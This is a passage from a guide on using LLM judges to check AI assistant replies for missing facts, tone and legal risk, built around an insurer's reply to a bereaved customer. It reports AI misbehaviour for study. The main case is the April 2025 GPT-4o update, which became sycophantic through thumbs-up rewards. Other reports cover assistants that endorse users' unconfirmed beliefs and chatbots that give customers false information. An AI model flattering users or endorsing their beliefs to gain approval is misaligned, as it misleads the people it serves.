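A judge can correctly mark an answer as incomplete but for the wrong reason. When a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their accounts of what was missing fully matched in only 24.6% of cases, partly matched in 45.2%, and were entirely different in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge listed advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. Revising the answer to address the judge's comments would have made it longer without adding the clinician's warning.

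GPT-5 Mini made these comparisons using a few hand-labelled examples, so the percentages are approximate. Stronger judges were also available in 2026, but the choice of model is only part of the difficulty. The transcript limits what could be missing from a scribe's note, whereas almost any medical answer could mention another risk, symptom or exception. To write the list, the judge needs medical knowledge and has to guess the patient's circumstances and decide which of many true things this person needs to hear.

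The task is easier if the team supplies a source for the essential facts. For common questions, a clinician could list these facts in advance or choose a guideline for the model to take them from. For unusual questions, the team should assume that an automated completeness check will miss a great deal and have clinicians review a sample of the answers.

### When a complete answer is too long

A check for missing facts could push an assistant towards longer and longer answers. A customer given two pages of policy terms has every fact but may still miss the deadline. The measured results partly support this concern. When DeLucia's judges wrongly called an answer incomplete, the most common reason was that the answer lacked something the clinician considered inessential. Such cases made up 50% to 81% of false alarms, depending on the rubric, and the figure was highest for checklists. If developers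 optimised an assistant against a judge like that, it would learn to pad its answers.

Grading missing facts by importance is the main protection against false alarms. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule to flag notes that lacked any critical or supporting fact, the detection rate rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the rule also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave out supporting facts. A fact should count as critical only if a reader could make a serious mistake without it. By that test, the 30-day deadline is critical and the 14-day rule is not, since this family can claim without it.

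A complete answer doesn't have to be long. The insurer's reply has 55 words in its English version. The following has 39 and contains both critical facts as well as the request for the certificate:

> I am sorry that your father has died. Your family can claim the premium back, whenever he bought the policy. Please send us his death certificate within 30 days of his death, and a colleague will check the claim.

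Sometimes the critical facts won't all fit in a short reply, for instance when the answer depends on which of six policies the customer holds. The assistant should then ask which policy it is before explaining the rules. A presence check would fail that reply for leaving out the deadline, so the test case needs its own criterion that requires a question. A presence check would also pass a long document that doesn't mention the deadline until page nine, so for long documents the team can check for the critical facts in the opening paragraph alone.

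## Checking tone

A reply can contain every fact its reader needs and still have the wrong tone. The word "tone" covers two separate questions. Surface tone is what a rater can read off the text, such as whether it is polite, warm or formal, asks a question or gives advice. Situational tone is whether those features suit what the reader has just written. "Great news!" is cheerful in any message, but it suits a customer whose lost suitcase has turned up and hurts one whose father has died. Likewise, a two-line answer may be considerate or cold, and a user about to act on a wrong assumption may need a reply that disagrees. (Politeness norms also vary by country, as the section on cultural fit explains.)

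### What judges can read off the text

LLM judges are much more reliable on surface tone. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models answered 21 questions about each conversation. The table shows agreement on six of the questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. Agreement is measured by a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

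| Question about the supporter's messages | Experts with each other | Experts with the model | Experts with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they ask questions and encourage the partner to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did they give practical support, such as advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Did they shift the focus to themselves? | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Did they paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
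| Were they appropriate to the conversation and on topic? | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Did they dismiss the partner's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other on visible behaviours, such as asking questions or giving advice. It did much worse on whether a message was appropriate or dismissed someone's feelings, which requires comparing the message with the situation. Each figure is rough because it comes from only about 50 conversations. The pattern also has exceptions, such as whether a message is easy to understand, a surface feature on which agreement was below 0.3 both among the experts and between them and the model. Most of the messages were probably easy to understand, which would leave little variation to agree on.

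*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 open-weight models' scores for 1,400 replies to hate speech with experts' scores and found a similar split. For aggressiveness, which is mostly a surface feature, the best model's ranking of the replies had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ranking. For suitability, meaning whether someone could post the reply without editing it, no correlation exceeded 0.05. Current judges may do better, since most of the models date from 2024 and four of the 12 gave every reply the same score in almost every test.

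Combining these judges' verdicts would help little, because the judges agreed with one another far more than with the experts. When choosing the more coherent of two replies, two of the models had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but one of them had a kappa of only 0.21 with the experts.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, tested five older chatbots on simulated users who defended questionable behaviour and grew more hostile. GPT-4o scored the replies on four qualities, and every chatbot scored highest on respectful tone. Many polite replies still failed. Some chatbots repeated the same refusal word for word or gave a flat stock answer to a user who was getting angrier. Others offered one sentence of sympathy, then moved straight to a general moral lesson.

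Three trained annotators checked 70 of these conversations. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.65 on empathy and 0.54 on respectful tone, but only 0.34 on ethical guidance, which includes whether the chatbot recognised a wrong and responded to it well. The weakness seems to lie with GPT-4o, because the annotators were about as reliable on ethical guidance (0.69) as on respectful tone (0.68). Deng and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their suggestion that people agree less about ethics.

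The encouraging result for empathy may depend on how different the conversations are. In *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two judges and two clinical experts rated simulated therapy sessions for empathy from 1 to 5. The judges' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.01 and 0.03). One likely reason is that the scores had little room to vary, since the judges' averages were 4.90 and 4.98 on the sessions that both rated in full. Deng's set included one very weak chatbot, which makes it easier for a judge to rank conversations correctly. An insurer comparing two versions of the same assistant is closer to Meng's case, where a single empathy score was useless.

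### When agreement sounds like comfort

Some failures of tone are hard to notice because the text sounds kind. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measures three things a supportive reply can do. Suppose a user is upset because a friend cancelled dinner. "It makes sense that you're hurt" comforts the user (Soothe). "Perhaps she was exhausted" offers another way to see the event (Reframe). "She obviously doesn't care about you" treats the user's suspicion as a fact (Endorse). Endorse also covers agreeing with the user about who is to blame.

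The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, checked about 9,000 replies for nine behaviours, three for each measure. The judges decided whether a behaviour was present, then rated its strength from 1 to 4.

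The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the two personas' replies differed from the replies with no special instruction. The last row comes from a separate test in which members of the public rated helpfulness from 0 to 4.

| | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| Average helpfulness rating (2.73 with no instruction) | 2.87 | 2.78 |

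The friend and therapist personas were both more comforting than the plain version, but the friend agreed with users more and offered fewer other perspectives, while the therapist agreed less and offered more. These shifts were modest. The share of replies that stated other people's motives or future events as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist, but the friend was no more likely to make the conversation more emotional. A check for angry or dramatic language would therefore miss most of the difference between them.

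The helpfulness ratings didn't reveal it either. Each of the 94 raters read one post and its three replies without knowing which persona had written each reply. The 90% confidence interval for the gap between friend and therapist ran from −0.08 to 0.27 points, so a large difference in perceived helpfulness is unlikely.

To check the judges' labels, two annotators from a university counselling programme rated 60 of the replies. The public raters also looked for the nine behaviours, using a simplified version of the rubric. The next table compares the groups. The last two rows count a behaviour as present or absent only when both annotators agreed.

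| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, one trained annotator with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Kappa, each LLM judge with the annotators' average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Kappa, public average with the annotators' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Detection rate, majority of public raters | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate, majority of public raters | 41% | 20% | 14% |

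The judges tracked the trained annotators better than the public raters did on all three measures. The public raters missed 12 of 30 clear instances of endorsement, even though they had a rubric describing what to look for. With so few instances, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Even so, adding untrained reviewers to catch what a judge misses, as teams often do, is unlikely to catch this fault reliably.

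The trained annotators' agreement with each other on Endorse was only 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. An average of two people's ratings is more stable than either person's alone, so the judges' higher figures don't mean that they outperformed the annotators. The researchers also chose the 60 replies to cover both low and high endorsement, which tends to raise kappa. Agreement would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where strong endorsement is rarer.

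Whether experts should set the standard is also debatable. In Kumar's study, some of the people who had asked for support rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions that allowed a comparison, the crowd's ratings were closer to these recipients' ratings than the experts' were, although all the agreement was weak. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the recipients both gave generous scores. Experts and recipients may also be judging different things. Recipients are the best source on whether a reply felt supportive, but a user who believes that her friend doesn't care about her won't object when the assistant agrees.

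Raters asked "Was this reply helpful?" may reward comfort and endorsement together. A rubric can avoid this by naming the behaviour to look for. For example, one of Chi's questions is whether the reply states someone's motives, or how things will turn out, as fact. A judge can answer that by pointing to a sentence. Teams that borrow the rubric should first fix its strength scale. For several behaviours, level 1 describes a reply that doesn't show the behaviour, although the judge is only supposed to use the scale after finding it.

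The judges were also told to describe what a reply did and to ignore whether it suited the situation. Their agreement with the annotators therefore shows that they can detect endorsement, but someone still has to decide whether the endorsement is appropriate. If a user has clearly been cheated, for example, an assistant that refuses to agree is failing them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

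The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so this reward carried the same risk as optimising an assistant against a flawed judge. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

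Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests in areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on the model's behaviour. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that people liked the update. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems.

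OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of these testers said the update felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results were good and users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

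Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, including those of personality, block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that no single default personality can suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

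This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how good the tests looked or how many testers had doubts. It is also a single case, chosen because it went wrong. Testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and a company that blocked a release over every doubt might never release anything. A better response is to turn the doubt into something a test can measure. For example, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same angry messages and counted how often each agreed with the user's account.

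### Label the situation, then ask narrow questions

A tone check can separate description from judgement in the same way. First, a person or model labels the situation from the user's message alone, so the reply can't influence the label. The labels should record what has happened to the user, whether they want information, comfort or an opinion, and whether anyone has confirmed their account of events. As with any criterion, two people should test the labels on the same messages.

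Next, a judge answers yes-or-no questions about what the reply does, and ordinary code compares the judge's answers with a table of the behaviours the team wants in each situation. People who know the users write this table in advance, so the judge never has to decide whether a reply is suitable. The table should also settle cases on which experts disagree, such as how far the assistant may side with an angry customer. These cases matter most when a user is venting, because in Chi's study replies to venting posts contained more endorsement than replies to requests for advice.

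The table has to depend on the situation because no behaviour is always right. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), notes that the same phrasing can be validating in one context and patronising in another. In the study, 968 people practised supporting a simulated partner with a problem, such as a death in the family or a lost job. A model scored their messages on six behaviours. The three desirable ones were encouraging the partner to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding. The three undesirable ones were giving unrequested advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings. Coaching improved people's scores on all six, and independent raters tended to find the resulting conversations more empathic.

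Those partners wanted someone to listen, but the bereaved customer wants to know whether her family can have the money back. An insurer that encouraged her to talk about her feelings would therefore be intrusive. Her label might be "father died last week; wants information; blames nobody". The table below applies five questions to the assistant's original reply and to the 39-word version from the previous section.

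| Question about the reply | Wanted for this label | Original reply | 39-word reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it mention the death? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it express sympathy? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it contain upbeat phrases or exclamation marks? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it describe her feelings or ask about them? | No | No | No |
| Does it start answering her question by the third sentence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

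The original reply gets three of the five questions wrong. These questions could replace the rubric's criterion "keeps to a sober tone throughout", which two graders might easily interpret differently. The developers can also use them to see what to change.

If the daughter had also written "I don't know how I'm going to get through this", her message would need a different label. The insurer might then want more than one sentence of sympathy and an offer to talk to a person. The same 39-word reply would fail under that label.

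### Testing pairs of situations

A good reply to one bereaved customer doesn't show that the assistant took the death into account, because the assistant may express sympathy to everyone. To test this, the insurer can write pairs of messages that differ in one fact. For example, the customer's father has died in one message, and the customer has changed his mind about the trip in the other. The policy, the question and as much of the wording as possible stay the same.

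Suppose the insurer writes 40 such pairs, collects one reply to each message, and finds that the assistant expresses sympathy in 38 of the 40 replies about a death but also in 31 of the 40 about a change of plan. The assistant would have scored 95% on a test set containing only deaths. The pairs show that its sympathy mostly doesn't depend on the customer's news, probably because somebody added an instruction to sound caring. Forty different pairs are more informative than one pair repeated 40 times, because repetition only shows how the assistant handles that wording.

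Sometimes the facts that should change the reply aren't in the user's message. Suppose a customer writes, "You charged my father twice, and I'm sure somebody did it on purpose." The insurer can test the assistant once with an account record that shows two charges and once with a record that shows one. The reply should admit the error without accepting the accusation if there were two charges, and politely disagree if there was one. An assistant that apologises for double charging in both cases is endorsing whatever the customer believes. One that disputes the double charge in both cases is just as unresponsive to the facts, but it would pass an evaluation designed only to catch sycophancy.

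The insurer can test the judge by pairing the original cheerful reply with both the message about the death and the one about the change of plan. The judge should find upbeat phrases both times. But if the insurer also asks whether the tone suits the customer, the answer should be no for the death and could reasonably be yes for the change of plan. If the verdict on suitability is the same for both, the judge is probably grading the reply alone, perhaps because its prompt leaves out the customer's message.

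## Checking legal risk

A judge needs the reply and the customer's message to check tone, but these may not contain the facts that determine legal risk, which are who is speaking, to whom, in which country, under what licence, and with what consequence. If her father's insurer tells the daughter "You'll have your money back within a week", she may be able to hold the company to it, whereas nobody owes her anything if a neighbour says the same. A commercial broker might get less protection than a consumer. If the daughter had already posted the death certificate when she read a misleading reply, she would lose nothing by reading it and would probably have no damages to claim.

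A sentence can also create legal liability in several ways, each with its own test. Under most of them, the company can be liable even if the statement is literally true.

### Promises and misstatements to customers

The best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), closely resembles the insurer's problem. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided it as a small claim. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, and Air Canada refused.

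The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading", that it made the statement carelessly, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

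The decision carries little formal weight because, as Business Law Today points out, it does not come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called the decision's analysis rather superficial. It also leaves a gap, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them. But a German court seems to have reached the same view on the narrower question of who is responsible for what a chatbot says. Gradient Flow's *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common* describes a ruling that held a company responsible when its chatbot invented a doctor's credentials.

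A fact-checker with access to the linked page could have caught the false statement by Air Canada's chatbot. But the test also covers true statements if they are misleading. The insurer's 14-day sentence is true, but if the daughter relies on it and misses the 30-day deadline, she could make the same five arguments. Damages would aim to put her where she would have been without the misstatement, with the premium in her account. Her claim would fall under German law, where the details differ, but German courts also read a statement as a reasonable recipient would understand it.

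### Misleading omissions in consumer law

Consumer law deals with omissions more directly. Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) prohibits traders from leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information or giving it too late counts as leaving it out. Article 6 covers misleading statements, even factually correct ones.

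The directive covers what happens after a purchase as well as advertising and sales. Its definition of a decision includes whether to exercise a right under a contract, which is what the daughter is deciding. In a 2015 case against the Hungarian cable company UPC, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving wrong information even to a single customer, about when his subscription ended, could be a misleading practice. Courts allow for the limits of the medium, so a text message can leave out more than a brochure can, but an insurer would struggle to argue that a chat window had no room for another sentence.

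The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied a similar standard since its 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. In 1992, a federal appeals court applied this standard and upheld an FTC order against Kraft's advertisements for cheese slices. Kraft truthfully advertised that each slice contained five ounces of milk. Viewers could infer that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium.

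If the insurer were American, the FTC standard would mostly not apply, because federal law leaves insurance regulation largely to the states. A judge could grade the reply against the wrong country's law, or against a law from the right country that covers a different industry, and still produce a convincing explanation.

### Advice that needs a licence

Laws restrict who may give professional advice, so even good advice can be unlawful. Under EU financial law, investment advice means a personal recommendation to a client about a transaction in financial instruments. "This fund rose 8% last year" is information, while "With your pension, you should move into this fund" is probably advice. A firm needs authorisation to give such advice, even if the fund later does well. Medical licensing laws also restrict who may diagnose and treat patients.

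Germany's Legal Services Act applies to work on another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice decided that the Act didn't cover Smartlaw, an online contract generator, because the software assembled contracts from prepared passages according to the user's answers, much like a book of forms. That reasoning doesn't clearly protect a chatbot that reads a customer's description of her father's will and tells her who inherits.

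By contrast, section 6 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act generally requires an insurer to advise its policyholders when it can see a reason to, even after they have bought the policy. A death might well be such a reason, though a lawyer would have to decide whether the duty extends to the policyholder's family. So the insurer may have to explain the insurance policy to the daughter but may not be allowed to advise her about the inheritance, and she could ask about both in one message.

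### Defamation and copied text

A defamatory statement damages an identifiable person's reputation with someone else. In most places the law protects true statements, but what a statement implies must be true as well as its words. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), a newspaper reported that a woman went to the Nichols home, found her own husband there with Mrs Nichols, and shot Mrs Nichols. The report left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were also in the room. Readers would infer an affair, and the Supreme Court of Tennessee held that the literal truth of each sentence was no defence. An insurer's AI assistant could mislead in the same way by telling a customer that the company had refused a garage's last three invoices, without adding that a fault in the insurer's own software was the cause.

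This is also paltering, but it harms a third person. The inference test described earlier still works if the checker writes down what a reader would believe about everyone named in the reply. The burden of proof also depends on the country. In England, a defendant who argues that a statement is true has to prove it, while in the US the person suing usually has to prove it false if the subject is of public concern.

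The more exactly a model reproduces a protected text, the stronger the copyright case against its operator, so accuracy doesn't reduce this risk. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case about nine song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. The ruling was open to appeal when issued. Copyright is the easiest of these legal risks to check by machine, since code can search an output for long runs of words from a list of protected texts, but this search can't determine whether a licence or an exception for quotation applies.

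### Real sources that do not support the answer

Readers can follow an assistant's citations to check its answers, but those answers can still fail. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. An incorrect answer contains a false statement. An ungrounded answer is correct but cites nothing for its key claims. A misgrounded answer is correct but cites a source that does not support it. The paper's example is an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

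Checking that a citation exists would miss misgrounding and many errors of law. One tool, Lexis+ AI, described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and linked to a real decision, but Missouri's Supreme Court had struck down the law in that decision.

Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial legal research tools 202 questions in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each gave incorrect or misgrounded answers to just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool did so for one in three. These figures are dated, since the products have had more than two years to change. They also largely exclude omissions, because the researchers counted accurate answers as correct even if they addressed only part of the question.

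Courts are still dealing with invented material, a cruder fault than a soft failure. Joanna Goodman, writing in the *Law Gazette* in June 2026, cites a database of 1,598 decisions in cases where AI had produced such material, mostly case law. A lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up. In a LinkedIn post that Goodman quotes, David Howorth, a director at a contract software company, describes the harder problem of a real, plausible clause that is wrong for the matter. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check a court filing, but a bad clause in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute.

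### How well judges agree with lawyers

Several studies have compared LLM judges with lawyers, and the judges do well when lawyers have already written the criteria. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys write 413 questions on US law, each with a list of everything a correct answer must contain. To test the judges, three attorneys and three models graded 341 of these criteria across 45 answers. The models agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. This doesn't necessarily make the models better graders, because a majority verdict is a steadier standard to match than one attorney's grades. On whether a whole answer passed, the kappa was 0.71 for the model chosen as judge and 0.74 for the attorneys.

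The published error shares can be converted into the measures needed for a risk check. The results are approximate because the conversion depends on the share of criteria that a majority of the attorneys marked as failed, which was about 32%.

| Judge | Detection rate (failed criteria that the judge also failed) | False-alarm rate (met criteria that the judge failed) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 10% | 0.715 |
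| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91% | 14% | 0.726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 15% | 0.708 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini have nearly the same kappa, but Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out, which makes it a sensible choice for ranking models. A team looking for legal risk might prefer Gemini, which missed about half as many failures, if lawyers have time to review the extra false alarms.

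Other studies found somewhat lower agreement. In *LexRubric* (2026), a judge's verdicts on individual criteria agreed with those of three legal experts with an average kappa of 0.59. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, found about 0.60 for its two best judges and 0.59 between experts.

These averages hide particular weaknesses. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that lawyers were the strictest graders, while models passed answers that confused similar legal concepts. A model judge with that weakness might treat the right to cancel a policy and the right to reclaim the premium after a death as the same. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a judge's scores for patent drafts correlated with one attorney's scores at 0.72 overall, but at only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects. The judge's claim scores were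 close to the attorney's on average, so the drafts may have varied too little for a correlation to show.

Agreement among models can also hide a real legal dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Five answers reached the right result but left out a decisive statute, and the official rules did not specify a penalty for this. Two examiners gave those answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the first two examiners' range, and none consistently scored in the third's. A company that polled several models would have seen near-consensus on a question that divides qualified examiners. When the criteria don't cover a point, a lawyer should decide it and record the decision.

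Rubrics may also be the wrong tool for some legal work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to produce legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers' rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared documents in pairs, and 0.15 when they scored each document against an expert rubric, which took more than twice as long. Model graders showed the same pattern. The gap was smaller for single judgements, where comparisons favoured the document intended to be better 67% of the time and rubric scores did so 54% of the time. The rubrics may also have missed the qualities that the prompts changed. The results support using comparisons to choose between two versions of an assistant, but a release check still has to grade each reply on its own.

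Harvey, a legal software company, takes the opposite approach in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), where a task passes only if every criterion passes. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) justify this rule by arguing that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful. They describe about 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 criteria, roughly 60 per task. In July 2026 the best model in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) passed 93.6% of the criteria but only 14.2% of the tasks. By 19 November the leader in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, had passed 96.3% of the criteria and 27.1% of the tasks. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but both show that an average score is a poor guide to whether a document is safe to send.

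Neither account reports how often its judges agreed with lawyers. This matters more under all-pass grading. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of met criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a 60-criterion task fails about 45% of the time. Faulty criteria can also make good answers fail. Vals AI notes that Harvey had to remove 17 criteria that no answer could meet. If they had stayed, they could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass.

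None of these studies measures how well a judge detects legal exposure in ordinary customer replies. Their judges mostly graded long professional work against a lawyer's list. The test closest to the insurer's problem is *CompliBench* (2026), which planted violations of company guidelines in synthetic customer conversations. Even leading models were only modestly accurate. They flagged too many compliant turns and missed real violations, mainly because they misjudged which guideline applied. A small model trained on the benchmark's own data matched or beat them. Company guidelines aren't laws, but the hard part of a legal check is also working out which rule applies.

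### Turning duties into checks

Judges are better at applying a rule than at finding the right one, so a lawyer should find as many of the relevant rules as possible in advance. The procedure has five steps.

1. **List the duties.** For each country where the assistant operates, counsel lists what the company must and must not tell customers, given its licences. The routes above are a starting point. Gradient Flow also describes a product liability suit over ChatGPT's memory feature and a discrimination suit against Workday's hiring software, which a federal court has allowed to proceed.
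2. **Write a trigger and a statement for each duty.** The trigger is a fact that a model or a rule can recognise, such as "the customer reports a death". The statement is something the reply must then contain or avoid.
3. **Check fixed wording by rule.** Where counsel has approved an exact sentence, code can look for it, and no judge is needed.
4. **Check commitments against the policy.** A model lists everything the reply commits the company to and quotes the clause that supports each commitment. Code confirms that the quotation really appears in the policy. A separate call then decides whether the clause supports the commitment, including its conditions.
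5. **Send the rest to counsel.** This includes replies where a duty applies but no rule settles it, and messages that fit no trigger but mention lawyers, liability or a dispute.

A model can help draft the list in step 1, but Karkehabadi and colleagues' due diligence results suggest that a lawyer should choose what stays on it. Two sources support breaking a broad legal question into narrow ones. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard et al. (2025) split legal answers into small units of information, which brought automated grades closer to experts' grades and increased agreement among the experts. Gradient Flow reports a similar recommendation from Luminos, an AI risk-testing company. Instead of asking whether an advertisement is manipulative, Luminos asks narrower questions, such as whether it has a false countdown or a hidden fee. Luminos bases this recommendation on experience,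 not a controlled comparison.

The last part of step 4 is needed to catch misgrounding, where a cited clause exists but doesn't support the commitment. In *Legal Research Bench*, 4.3% of runs met every criterion but still failed because a link was invalid or led to something other than the authority claimed. A misgrounded clause would pass even that link check, because the link works and leads to the clause cited.

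The table shows how four duties apply to the insurer's original reply and to the 39-word replacement from the section on missing information. A German lawyer would have to confirm each row.

| Where the duty comes from | Trigger | Required or forbidden | Original reply | 39-word reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law, duty to advise | Customer reports a policyholder's death | Must include the right to claim, the 30-day deadline and the certificate | Fails | Passes |
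| Contract and misstatement | Reply mentions repayment | Must not promise payment before a claims handler approves it | Fails | Passes |
| Wording approved by counsel | Reply explains how to claim after a death | Must include "After 30 days we can no longer refund the premium" | Fails | Fails |
| Legal Services Act | Customer asks who inherits the money | Must not assess her case; must suggest a lawyer or notary | Does not apply | Does not apply |

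The commitment check finds two commitments in the original reply. The first is that customers can cancel within 14 days for a full refund. A clause in the policy supports this sentence, so it passes, even though it is the sentence that misleads her. The first and third rows of the table catch what is missing, because they require particular statements. The second commitment is "we'll have your dad's money back to you in no time". The model might accurately quote the 14-day clause for this as well. But the commitment fails because the clause depends on a purchase date that nobody has asked for, the bereavement exception depends on a certificate that nobody has sent, and neither includes a promise about speed.

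The insurer should also test this check with a changed claims record. If the record now shows that a handler has approved the payment, "we will refund the premium" is fine, and a check that still flags it is using only the wording and ignoring the record.

The shorter reply asks for the certificate "within 30 days of his death" but doesn't mention that the family loses the refund after that, a fault that earlier checks missed. A grieving reader could mistake the deadline for a polite request. Adding the approved sentence fixes this, and code can then confirm that the sentence is there.

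Suppose the daughter adds, "My brother says the money is his." A lawyer would need to decide whether the assistant may explain whom the insurer will pay, without advising on the inheritance. The lawyer's answer becomes a new row with its own trigger, so the next such message doesn't need legal review. Each row should also include a date and its approver's name, because the law and the policy terms change.

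### Disclaimers and refusals

A company might try to avoid liability with a disclaimer under the chat window, such as "This assistant can make mistakes. Please check important information." The best support for this approach is *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that the output could be wrong and had soon found that the claim was false. The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part and no damages.

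The daughter, by contrast, is asking a company about its own contract, and the company is the obvious place to check. Air Canada lost *Moffatt* even though its wrong answer linked to the correct page, which is more than a general warning does. The FTC likewise warns in its policy statement that fine print may not correct a misleading impression. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a well-drafted contract term would have helped, so counsel may still want one.

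Warnings don't reliably change what people do. Goodman describes a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons who gave a London court inaccurate material from an AI tool. The judge could see the chat transcript, which showed that the tool had repeatedly reminded its user to check the citations. A recently bereaved customer could ignore such reminders too, since even a trained lawyer can.

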